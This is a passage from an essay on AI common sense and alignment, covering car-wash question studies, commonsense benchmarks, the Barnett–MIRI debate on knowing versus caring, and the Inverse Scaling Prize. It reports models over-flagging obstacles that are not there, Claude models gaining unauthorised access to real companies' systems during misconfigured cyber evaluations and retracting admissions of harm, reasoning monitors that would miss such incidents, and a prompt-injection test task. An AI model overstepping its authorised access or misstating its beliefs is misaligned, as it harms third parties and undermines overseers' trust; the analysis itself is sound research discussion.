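Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the distance affects the answer. They used seven open-weight models, because they could read the exact probabilities these models give to each word, and calculated

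s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A score of 0 means the model is evenly split, and a positive score means it favours walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 (odds of 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to 1).

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that had taken in the need for the car should favour driving at every distance. Instead, the scores for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the scores for coffee, only from a lower starting point. With invented numbers, a typical model behaved like this:

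| Distance | Score for coffee | Score for the car wash (5 lower) | Answer about the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | +8 | +3 | walk |
| 500 m | +6 | +1 | walk |
| 2 km | +2 | −3 | drive |

The six models that failed give some weight to the need for the car, but at short distances their habit of recommending a walk outweighs it. They switched to recommending driving at distances somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

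The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six wordings, but Li and colleagues don't think it reasoned differently from the other six. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it only slightly favoured walking, with a score of 0.9. The car wash lowered its scores by 2.5 on average, and a drop of that size from 0.9 would give about −1.6, or odds of 5 to 1 for driving. It seems to have been right mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. In Wunderlich's test, which used slightly different wording, it answered "drive" once in ten tries.

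These scores describe a first reaction, because the method makes a model answer immediately after the question. Several of these models normally work through a problem in writing first. The experiment explains well where the wrong answer comes from, but it can't show how often written reasoning would lead a model to correct it.

### Models that say "drive" too often

A model can also get the car wash question right by always recommending the more cautious option. Li and colleagues tested for this with CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday questions. As in a Winograd schema, the two versions of each question differ by only a word or two. An unstated obstacle rules out the easy option in one version, and the change in wording removes that obstacle in the other. One pair swaps a couch, which is too heavy to carry, for a lamp.

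Human raters chose which questions to include, and the researchers fixed the set before they ran any model on it. They then scored ten models by

S = P(cautious option when the obstacle is there) − P(cautious option when it is not)

A model that always picks the cautious option gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect model gets 1.

| | Cautious option, obstacle there | Cautious option, no obstacle | S |
|---|---|---|---|
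| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an obstacle, but in almost a fifth of the cases without one, it answered as if there were one. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real obstacle, so a test containing only questions like the car wash would overrate all of them. The human figure is slightly inflated because the researchers dropped questions on which the raters disagreed.

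Li and colleagues tested the models available in July 2026, five months after the original question became famous. The models did worst when something, such as the car, had to be at the destination. They chose correctly in 73% of those cases (47% for GPT-5.4), compared with at least 92% for every other kind of obstacle. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

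### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

These models can almost certainly state that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so missing the car wash question looks more like a small example of Bar-Hillel's problem of picking out the relevant facts than a gap in knowledge.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a 100-metre version of the question, 20 times under each of several conditions. With the bare question, it never said "drive". Telling it that it was an expert adviser made no difference. Telling it also that the user owned a Honda Civic parked in the driveway raised its score to 6 out of 20. When Jo instead kept the expert role and had the model write down the situation and the task before answering, it got 17 out of 20, although this added no new facts. The model had described the task as getting the car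 to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

When the model answered the bare question wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. The model then corrected its answer 95% of the time. The follow-up almost gives the answer away, but the model could use the hint only because it had already learned the relevant fact. For this question at least, the mistake was clearly an elicitation failure.

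A larger test seems to give a similar result. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built SaliTrap from 1,145 requests that can't work, padded with numbers that could prompt a calculation. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres underwater, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and refuse to make a plan that ignores it.

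The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

These rates do not estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues tested each draft on a strong reasoning model and kept the ones it failed. When the model noticed the problem in a request, they had another model rewrite the request to hide it better. They say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided only 14.4% of SaliTrap's traps, but it accounted for 99% of the obstacles in Li and colleagues' pairs, which people had selected without looking at any model's answers. The formats also differ, since a model has to raise the problem unprompted in SaliTrap but chooses between two options in the pairs.

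Sometimes a model mentioned the problem but went along with the request. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of the questions. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked again without the misleading framing, either pointing out the problem or just asking about the underlying fact. Each model then gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. The paper concludes that the framing suppresses knowledge the models have.

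That conclusion is probably right, but this experiment gives it only limited support, because the researchers asked again only where a model had already mentioned the problem and so obviously had the knowledge. Often a model showed no sign of noticing the problem, as with DeepSeek-R1 on 59.7% of the questions. It noticed the problem but complied anyway on 16.1%. The better reason to think the unnoticed cases are elicitation failures too is that the facts are so simple. It would be odd if a model that can explain how a sieve works did not know that water runs through a slotted spoon.

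If models already have the knowledge, better instructions should help them use it. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check first whether a task is possible made it avoid many more traps. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that called every request impossible would also do well. Li and colleagues, whose pairs can detect this bias, tried three prompts on each of four models, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically significant improvement, of about 0.04 in S. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it report more obstacles that weren't there. Jo never tried a version of the car wash question in which walking was correct, such as going there to buy a gift card, so some of the improvement Jo found may also have been a general shift towards "drive".

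### BrainBench and SimpleBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions of this kind, five in each of 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when your boat needs repairing. Another asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps when your internet connection is down. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% of its answers right and 74% of the questions right on every attempt. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%.

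The models averaged 40% on the category that includes the boat. Tang calls this near chance on questions any child could answer, but two versions of GPT-4o scored zero, and the other six models averaged about 53%. BrainBench has no formal human score, and Opper's survey makes it unsafe to assume that people would get everything right. Tang describes ten attempts per question but reports a total of 300 answers per model, which would be only three per question. The consistency figures may therefore reflect agreement across three attempts, which is easier to achieve than agreement across ten.

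Extra thinking raised scores by only about three points. It helped with questions about what people mean, but GPT-5.4 got worse at simple physics when it thought for longer. With five questions in a category, such changes could easily be due to chance.

An older test, SimpleBench, does have a human score, 83.7%, and models have now passed it. The test has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them with a trick. At launch, the best model scored 41.7%. By November 2025, SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% as of 8 September 2026. The test's website used to describe it as one where everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" the best models, but those words are now crossed out.

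The human score comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each, or 225 answers in all. Even if all nine were equally good, the standard error would be

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A true average anywhere from 79% to 89% would fit the data fairly well, so a lead of three points says little about who is better. Models also get some help. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the standard prompt tells them to pick "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint on a test full of tricks. But a rise of 45 points in about two years is much too large for either problem to explain.

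### Right once, or right every time

A model that usually gets an easy question right can still be unreliable. In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests this with 544 questions in groups of four similar ones. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

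The researchers built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy for people, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. As with SaliTrap, these are not typical questions, though the selection was much less strict.

The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on every repetition and every variant in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Some drop is unavoidable. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting four answers in a row right is

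0.97^4 ≈ 0.885

and for sixteen, which is four tries at each of four variants, it is

0.97^16 ≈ 0.614

At the other extreme, a model that always failed the same 3% of groups and passed the rest would score 97% no matter how many times it was asked. The top models fall in between, so their mistakes cluster on certain questions but aren't fully predictable. Each of the five also got at least one right answer in every group, so no group was beyond their ability.

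The difference between 97% and 86% hardly matters to someone who asks a chatbot one question, but it matters more for a program that has to get hundreds of easy steps right without anyone checking them.

Most of what remains difficult on this test is visual perception rather than common sense in the usual sense. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Only 16 of the 544 questions are in the category for commonsense and physical reasoning. Models trained mostly on text would probably have more trouble with pictures, as the video tests of physical common sense also suggested.

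### Do these mistakes mean that common sense is missing?

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis think such mistakes show that something fundamental is missing. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay from around the end of 2024, they grant that newer models no longer make the specific errors GPT-3 made, but point to new ones. An OpenAI model that Davis tested answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth. In someone else's simulation of a company, an AI agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to message, so it renamed another user after that colleague. Davis and Marcus argue that developers can fix any single example, but "examples keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found".

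The car wash question, which appeared about a year later, fits this prediction. Developers had not prepared for it, and most models failed. But the prediction is rather safe. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and many enjoy posting the chatbots' mistakes, so new examples will keep arriving as long as models make any. A steady or rising rate of failure on new easy questions that nobody selected for being hard for models would count in Marcus's favour.

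One reply to Marcus is that people don't have a perfect model of the world either. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022) argues that human thinking is a mess of patterns that looks like a model of the world when it works well. If so, a silly error doesn't prove that a whole faculty is missing. This view fits the finding that 28.5% of people would walk to the car wash.

Another reply is that the errors are rare, easy to fix with a better prompt, and becoming less common. The evidence that they are rare is fairly weak, because most of these tests use questions chosen to cause trouble, and none measures how often a model gives absurd advice in ordinary use. Prompting is also a doubtful remedy. A user who knows to ask where the car is doesn't need the chatbot's advice, and general instructions to be careful produced false alarms in Li and colleagues' tests. The scores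 on SimpleBench and the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on BrainBench are much stronger evidence that the errors are becoming less common.

Progress on the car wash question has been uneven. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, which the company set up after its first test, 36 of 49 models still chose walking. Many of them were older or smaller models. When Opper asked Claude Opus 4.8 separately, it answered that one should drive, because otherwise the dirty car would still be at home. By then the question was so well known that a new model could have learned the answer from its training text, so the version about tyres is a better test. Several strong models were still missing questions like it in July. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which lead on SimpleBench. Those two models would probably do better, but it would be worth testing them on the gift card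 question as well as the car wash question.

Marcus told Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025) that people need to program some of the rules of the world into AI systems. This claim that a particular method is necessary is close to the one behind Cyc. Jo's experiment counts somewhat against it, since supplying the facts about the car helped much less than having the model state its goal. Marcus could answer that rules built into an algorithm would apply every time, whereas a model can ignore a sentence in its prompt. That is a fair point about reliability, and Cyc's explicit chains of reasoning did have this advantage. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters on Li and colleagues' pairs, presumably without anyone programming in rules about objects such as couches.

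## Yudkowsky's wish-granting machine: understanding what people want and acting on it

A chatbot that tells someone to walk to the car wash has missed something the person wanted but didn't mention. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a far more powerful machine that goes wrong in a similar way. Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that AI much smarter than people would probably be disastrous. Since language models acquired a good deal of common sense, researchers have disagreed about what his story predicted and whether the models' success should make anyone more hopeful about alignment.

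### A mother in a burning building

In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. It has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English. You use a photograph to identify your mother and set the device to favour futures where she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device also avoids futures where you press its "regret" button, so a burning beam crushes you before you can reach it.

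The relative chance of each future is its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that the machine doesn't reset it. In Yudkowsky's example, the machine resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, which makes tails 99 times as likely as heads. With invented numbers, the fire might work like this:

| Outcome | Ordinary probability | Chance of no reset, gentle setting | Chance of no reset, steep setting |
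|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter leads her 20 metres away | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| An explosion throws her 200 metres | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

On the gentle setting, which accepts any distance of 20 metres or more, the rescue is 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. On the steep setting, which gives much more weight to greater distances, the explosion is 100 times as likely as the rescue. The goal is badly described in both cases, but it leads to disaster only when the machine is set to strongly favour extreme results.

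You could forbid the machine to cause explosions, but your mother might then fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky compares adding such exceptions to teaching a machine arithmetic by entering every sum as a separate fact. Cyc's staff faced a similar problem when they entered commonsense knowledge by hand. People reject a plan to blow up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die, not because they have stored a rule against it.

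You also want her unhurt and not traumatised. You would accept the family dog dying while fetching help, but would prefer that it survived. Yudkowsky thought a finite description could cover all the judgements a person would make, but it would be long. He measured its length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce those judgements. Since nobody can tell in advance which values a plan will affect, he concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A safe machine would have to share all your criteria, so you wouldn't need to make a wish.

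### What readers took it to predict

Taken literally, the story shows that a short physical description of a goal leaves out most of what people care about. That is still true, whatever language models can do. But people often told the story as a warning about what AI would fail to understand. When Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, retold it in *Value is complex and fragile* (2012), he wrote that a mind that hadn't evolved with us "won't share our common sense" and wouldn't know what not to do. Someone explaining to it how to make a cake, he wrote, would have to tell it not to use squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas.

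As a claim about knowledge, this is wrong for language models. They didn't evolve with people either, but training on human writing gave them the knowledge that a Toyota doesn't belong in a cake.

Other versions of the story combined two problems. According to the summary of Rational Animations' cartoon version, *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), the story shows why it is so hard to specify our values to a powerful machine and why nobody knows how to make an AI follow complex goals. A developer could solve the first problem without solving the second.

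In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI. He wrote that the essay was about how complex human values are, not about what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could predict or understand. That complexity matters, he said, because of what a superintelligence would have to want.

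### Barnett's argument

The best-known version of the opposing case came from the AI researcher Matthew Barnett in October 2023. Barnett did not accuse MIRI's researchers of believing that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He said repeatedly that they had never believed this, and he agreed that they had always expected it to be harder still to make an AI care. His argument went roughly as follows:

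1. Developers need a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, in a form they can inspect and use. They also need a system that actually pursues the good outcomes.
2. MIRI's researchers described both tasks as hard. They thought the first was hard largely because human values are complex.
3. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ordinary moral questions, and it usually does what people mean even when their literal words would allow something else.
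4. Developers will therefore soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good, and its answer will be about as reliable as an average person's.
5. The first task has turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers suggested, so they should now think alignment somewhat easier than they did before.

The argument depends on the difference between understanding values and giving people a usable account of them. A system could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. Barnett argued that GPT-4's judgements appear openly in its output, where developers can check them. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, that anyone had solved the second task, or that alignment is easy.

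Part of Barnett's evidence was a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional portrayal of AI, and explained that the goal Mickey gave the broom left out many other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

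MIRI's defenders replied that the broom example was meant to show how difficult it is to define even a small task so that a machine can pursue it as hard as possible without doing damage, not that the broom would misunderstand the word "fill". This is a fair account of the example, but it partly supports Barnett, because a system that fills in the unstated parts of a request removes some of that difficulty.

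### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought, since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He distinguished what a system can predict from what it prefers, and said MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Soares also remembered the old argument as being that an AI could of course learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, but that the hard part was making it care about them.

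One reason to expect caring to be harder is that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals. A system that is wrong about chemistry will make mistakes in chemistry, and probably elsewhere too. But suppose a system wants to calculate digits of pi, and has worked out that its developers will only keep it running if it is helpful. It will be just as helpful as a system that wants to help, so training would not favour one over the other.

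Barnett's supporters answered that developers decide what to reward in training, and can penalise bad conduct just as they penalise wrong answers. But developers can do this only when they see the conduct and recognise it as bad. A system that behaves well for the wrong reasons gets the same reward as one that behaves well for the right reasons, at least until it meets a situation where the two would act differently.

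Another reply was a thought experiment about a program that predicts text by simulating the physics of the whole universe. It would answer moral questions much as people do, because it would be simulating people answering them. But it would contain no separate idea of human welfare that developers could make into its goal, so good answers don't prove that a system contains one. The argument is logically sound, but it has little bearing on language models, which developers have in fact trained to follow instructions.

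The distinction between predicting and doing is also less clear for a chatbot, because a model that predicts what a helpful assistant would write, and then writes it, has helped. When GPT-4 follows the intended meaning of a request, that is evidence about how it behaves as well as what it knows. Anyone who says it is still "only predicting" should be able to say what behavior would count as caring. Otherwise no evidence could count against the claim, which is also the problem with Bender and Koller's claim about meaning.

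Some participants offered a more testable version. They granted that current models care about people's wishes in some sense, but said the hard part was making powerful systems care robustly. A system that cared robustly would keep acting on those wishes in unfamiliar situations, and when it was trying very hard to achieve something else.

### Did MIRI change its view?

MIRI's researchers drew this distinction well before GPT-4. Rob Bensinger, who later became one of Barnett's main opponents, wrote *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* in September 2013, nearly five years before the first GPT model. Some people had argued that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand the instruction to be friendly, so its makers would only have to give it that instruction. Bensinger replied that a superintelligence might understand our values better than we do and still pursue whatever goal its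 programmers had built in.

Other parts of the essay have aged less well. Bensinger assumed that programmers would start with a simple "seed" AI that would later improve itself. He thought they would have to write its goals in code before any machine could understand what they meant by friendliness, and that they couldn't ask the finished superintelligence how to build the seed. He also warned that teaching a machine what human sentences mean might be at least as hard as specifying human values.

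Instead, AI systems came to understand plain English while they were still far from superintelligent, and developers can use them to help build the next ones. Bensinger also thought it would be hard to set up feedback that rewards an AI for better answers to ethical dilemmas. Developers now routinely reward models for answers that people approve of, though people don't always approve of the right answer.

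MIRI's 2017 research agenda described both difficulties. It called writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form implausible, if not impossible. It also said that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would still have to be built to pursue them. It proposed having machines learn values from data, as they had learned to recognise cats in pictures. MIRI's researchers therefore thought specifying values was hard, as Barnett says, but didn't think people would have to do it all by hand.

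One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Yudkowsky had once praised a commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. His defenders point out that the remark allowed for a gap of up to a few decades between the two, so events haven't refuted it yet. Bensinger granted that MIRI should have been more explicit about how hard it is to get a system to adopt the intended goal at all.

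Yudkowsky and his colleagues were therefore restating their main claim, but the older texts had also based their pessimism on a second difficulty, which now looks smaller. Barnett was right to ask them to acknowledge this. It should change their overall view only a little if, as Soares had long said, most of the problem is pointing a powerful system at any chosen goal, but more if a model that can judge outcomes also helps to point the system at that goal.

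### Training a system against a judge

One of Barnett's critics objected that "ask GPT what's good" solves no more of the problem than "phone a stranger and ask what's good". But a model is more useful than a stranger because developers can consult it millions of times during training, with the full context each time. They can have it score another model's answers and adjust that second model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Its scores then shape what the second model does, beyond giving it information about human values.

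The judge also has to withstand a system that is looking for high scores. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful, but the judge mistakenly rates it above every good plan. If a system considers n plans at random and chooses the judge's favourite, the chance that it chooses a harmful one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

This probability is 0.1% for ten plans, 9.5% for a thousand and over 99.99% for a hundred thousand. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases, but a more thorough search is more likely to find its mistakes, much as the steep setting on the Outcome Pump finds the explosion. Matching an average person's judgement on ordinary cases may therefore not be enough, especially since Delphi approved of genocide when users added a few pleasant words.

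ChatGPT may have had a milder case of the same problem. Around 2023, one user asked it every week for a poem that didn't rhyme, and it kept producing rhymes. It could identify the rhyming words when asked, so it had the knowledge. An older OpenAI model without the same training on human ratings wrote unrhymed verse easily. The user blamed that training, presumably because raters had liked rhyming poems, although no one at OpenAI had set out to prevent unrhymed ones.

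In Yudkowsky's more drastic example, the judge is a person pressing a button, and a powerful AI may discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett expected developers to stay in control, because evaluating a plan is usually easier than coming up with one, and because they can use tools without goals of their own to help with the checking. They can also limit how hard a system searches and correct the judge's mistakes as they find them. This approach is reasonable as long as people can understand what the system proposes, but it is least reassuring when nobody can evaluate the system's plans, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

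Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that learning human concepts is not enough. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they allow that such concepts might get mixed up with an AI's drives. But they call caring in exactly the right way "a narrow target", and think most near misses would end badly for people. If they are right, a judge as good as an average person is a small step. Barnett's argument matters much more if a system that cares roughly as a decent person does would be safe enough. Nobody has yet tested either view on a superintelligence.

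### Models that discounted the evidence

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, investigated a case in which its models' conduct seemed not to match their knowledge. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions had described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured it, leaving the models connected to the internet.

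In its first account, in July, Anthropic attributed this to Claude's false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. An outside critic, in *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected that this explanation was too simple for a model that may reason its way towards the belief that suits it. Anthropic largely agreed in its September 2026 assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

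The most worrying case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed each piece of output the model had received, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the output that way in only about 1% of its steps. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address whether the output was real.

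These figures probably exaggerate the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model commented only when it happened to. The copies also hadn't seen the instructions, and a model that has been told it is in a simulation has good reason to expect convincing imitations.

Another experiment avoids most of these problems. Anthropic edited the evidence to make the setting look more real, then reran the model from a point just before it committed to its most harmful plan. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

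When told outright that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time with three steps in between. This resembles the elicitation failures on the car wash question, where a model had the relevant fact but needed a prompt to use it. The results with edited evidence are harder to explain this way, because the model went ahead after mentioning the possibility of real harm.

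It is also hard to know what the model believed. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when asked in a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it had admitted possible harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Tools for examining the model's internal activity gave weak signs that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

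Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the exercise permitted an attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Its knowledge of the rules affected its conduct, but it almost never checked whether they allowed what it was doing.

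All this supports the view that understanding what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it. It gives weaker support to the fear that an AI will have aims of its own, because Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned tasks and didn't try to hide what they did. They were more like the Outcome Pump than a scheming genie, since they pursued a stated goal and gave too little weight to what the instructions left out, although unlike the pump they could recognise what was missing.

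The setting was also unusual, because the models had been told to break into something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying that the setting was simulated, which this time was true. The lower rate is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether greater capability tends to make such conduct worse.

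The investigation also bears on Barnett's hope that models can judge other models. Anthropic tested several automatic monitors on records of the incidents, and its new system for blocking actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. Those monitors were newer than the incident, so Mythos 5 had presumably had no practice at evading them.

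## The Inverse Scaling Prize and reward-seeking: when more capable models do worse

Language models learned common sense without anyone deliberately teaching it, because it helps with their training task. If the same were true of good conduct, alignment would tend to improve as models became more capable. That seems to hold for some parts of alignment. But researchers have found tasks on which larger models do worse, and signs that one kind of training makes models more inclined to aim for whatever their grader rewards.

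### Why predicting text rewards common sense

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. COMET's developers minimised a loss over the endings of graph entries, and ordinary pretraining minimises the average over every word:

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ P(actual next word)

The sum runs over the N words of the text, and the loss comes out in bits per word.

Suppose a text says that the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big, and then continues, "Nobody needs such an enormous trophy." A model that can't tell which object is too big might give "trophy" and "suitcase" 50% each as the last word. Its loss on that word is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. A model that is 95% sure of "trophy" has a loss of −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. A model that is confidently wrong, giving the right word only 5%, has a loss of about 4.3 bits. But a model that is 95% sure, and right 95% of the time, still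 averages only about 0.29 bits.

Few words depend on an inference like this. If one in a thousand did, getting them all right would lower the average loss by 0.001 bits at most. Learning grammar and common phrases lowers the loss much more, so a small model will mostly learn those. A larger model has capacity left over for patterns that lower the loss only slightly, which may help explain why common sense arrived as developers increased scale.

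### What the loss leaves out

Learning what people value also lowers a model's loss. A model predicts an advice column better if it has learned what people consider selfish, and a novel better if it has learned that a character will resent a broken promise.

Being disposed to act on those values need not lower a model's loss. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to words that somebody has already written. Two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they might behave differently when put in charge of a power station. Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting what people want and preferring it therefore applies to the training procedure.

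Text also includes the words of swindlers, propagandists and people who are bad at arithmetic, and a model has to predict those too. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a case involving Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. Larger versions wrote better code overall, but they lost more of their accuracy when the code they had to continue contained subtle bugs. More buggy code tends to follow buggy code, so a good predictor will write more bugs even if it could have written better code.

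One objection is that a chatbot acts by writing what it predicts, so imitating people would give it their dispositions as well as their knowledge. Most people who answer a stranger's question online are trying to help, so a model that imitates them will usually help too. This is a good reason not to picture a pretrained model as an alien that has read a lot about us.

The objection leaves open which people the model will imitate, though. Pretraining teaches it to continue a fraudster's email as well as a nurse's, and developers then use fine-tuning to pick out one character, the helpful assistant. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that this character may not stay stable under reinforcement learning. In that process, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. However, Geodesic's *toy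 models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* suggests that what a model learns from reinforcement can depend heavily on the strategies it tries early on. If that holds for real systems, decent habits learned from text could matter a good deal.

Developers could also change what pretraining rewards. McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Korbak and others, who built human preferences into the pretraining objective and got much better trends on toxic language. So the neutrality is a feature of ordinary pretraining, not of all training on text.

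### A prize for tasks that larger models fail

In 2022 McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks that show inverse scaling, where language models do worse as they get larger. The organisers tested entries on models whose training computation ranged over a factor of about 100,000, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants couldn't experiment with. They also had people check samples of the winning tasks, and the checkers agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

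The contest received 99 entries, and 11 won $5,000 each. Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize or a second prize, largely because no entry showed convincingly that the failures would have serious consequences in the real world.

The last column of this table shows what happened when Google researchers later tried the tasks on PaLM, a larger family of models.

| Task | Example | Proposed cause | Trend with PaLM |
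|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing the typo "prios" | Strong prior | Fell, then rose |
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | Strong prior | Fell, then rose |
| Redefine | Give the first digit of π after redefining π as 462 | Strong prior | Fell |
| Prompt Injection | Capitalise a sentence that says to ignore previous instructions | Strong prior | Fell |
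| Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Unwanted imitation | Fell, then rose |
| Pattern Match Suppression | End the sequence A, B, A, B, A unexpectedly | Distractor task | Fell |
| NeQA | Is a beagle *not* a type of dog, or *not* a type of pigeon? | Distractor task | Fell, then rose |
| Sig Figs | Round 93,786.33 to two significant digits, not two decimal places | Distractor task | Fell, then rose |
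| Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that would explain why Eric changed his dinner plans | Distractor task | Fell |
| Hindsight Neglect | Say whether a bad bet was wise when the gambler happened to win | Misleading examples | Fell, then rose |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve for c after examples whose answers are nearly all the same | Misleading examples | Rose |

McKenzie and colleagues proposed the causes in the third column. A strong prior is a memorised pattern that overrides the instructions in the prompt, as when a model completes the proverb about absence with "fonder". Unwanted imitation means copying people's mistakes, which a model might do with the argument about John's dog because many people get it wrong. In the last two tasks, the prompt includes worked examples that are correct but suggest the wrong rule. Every gambler in the examples who made a good bet also won, so a model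 may learn to judge a bet by whether it won.

A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. The beagle question shows how it can make a better model score worse. In an example with invented numbers, a small model might fail to follow the format and score 50% by guessing. A medium-sized model has learned that beagles are dogs but misses the "not", so its greater common sense leads it to score only 20%. A large model also accounts for the "not" and scores 90%.

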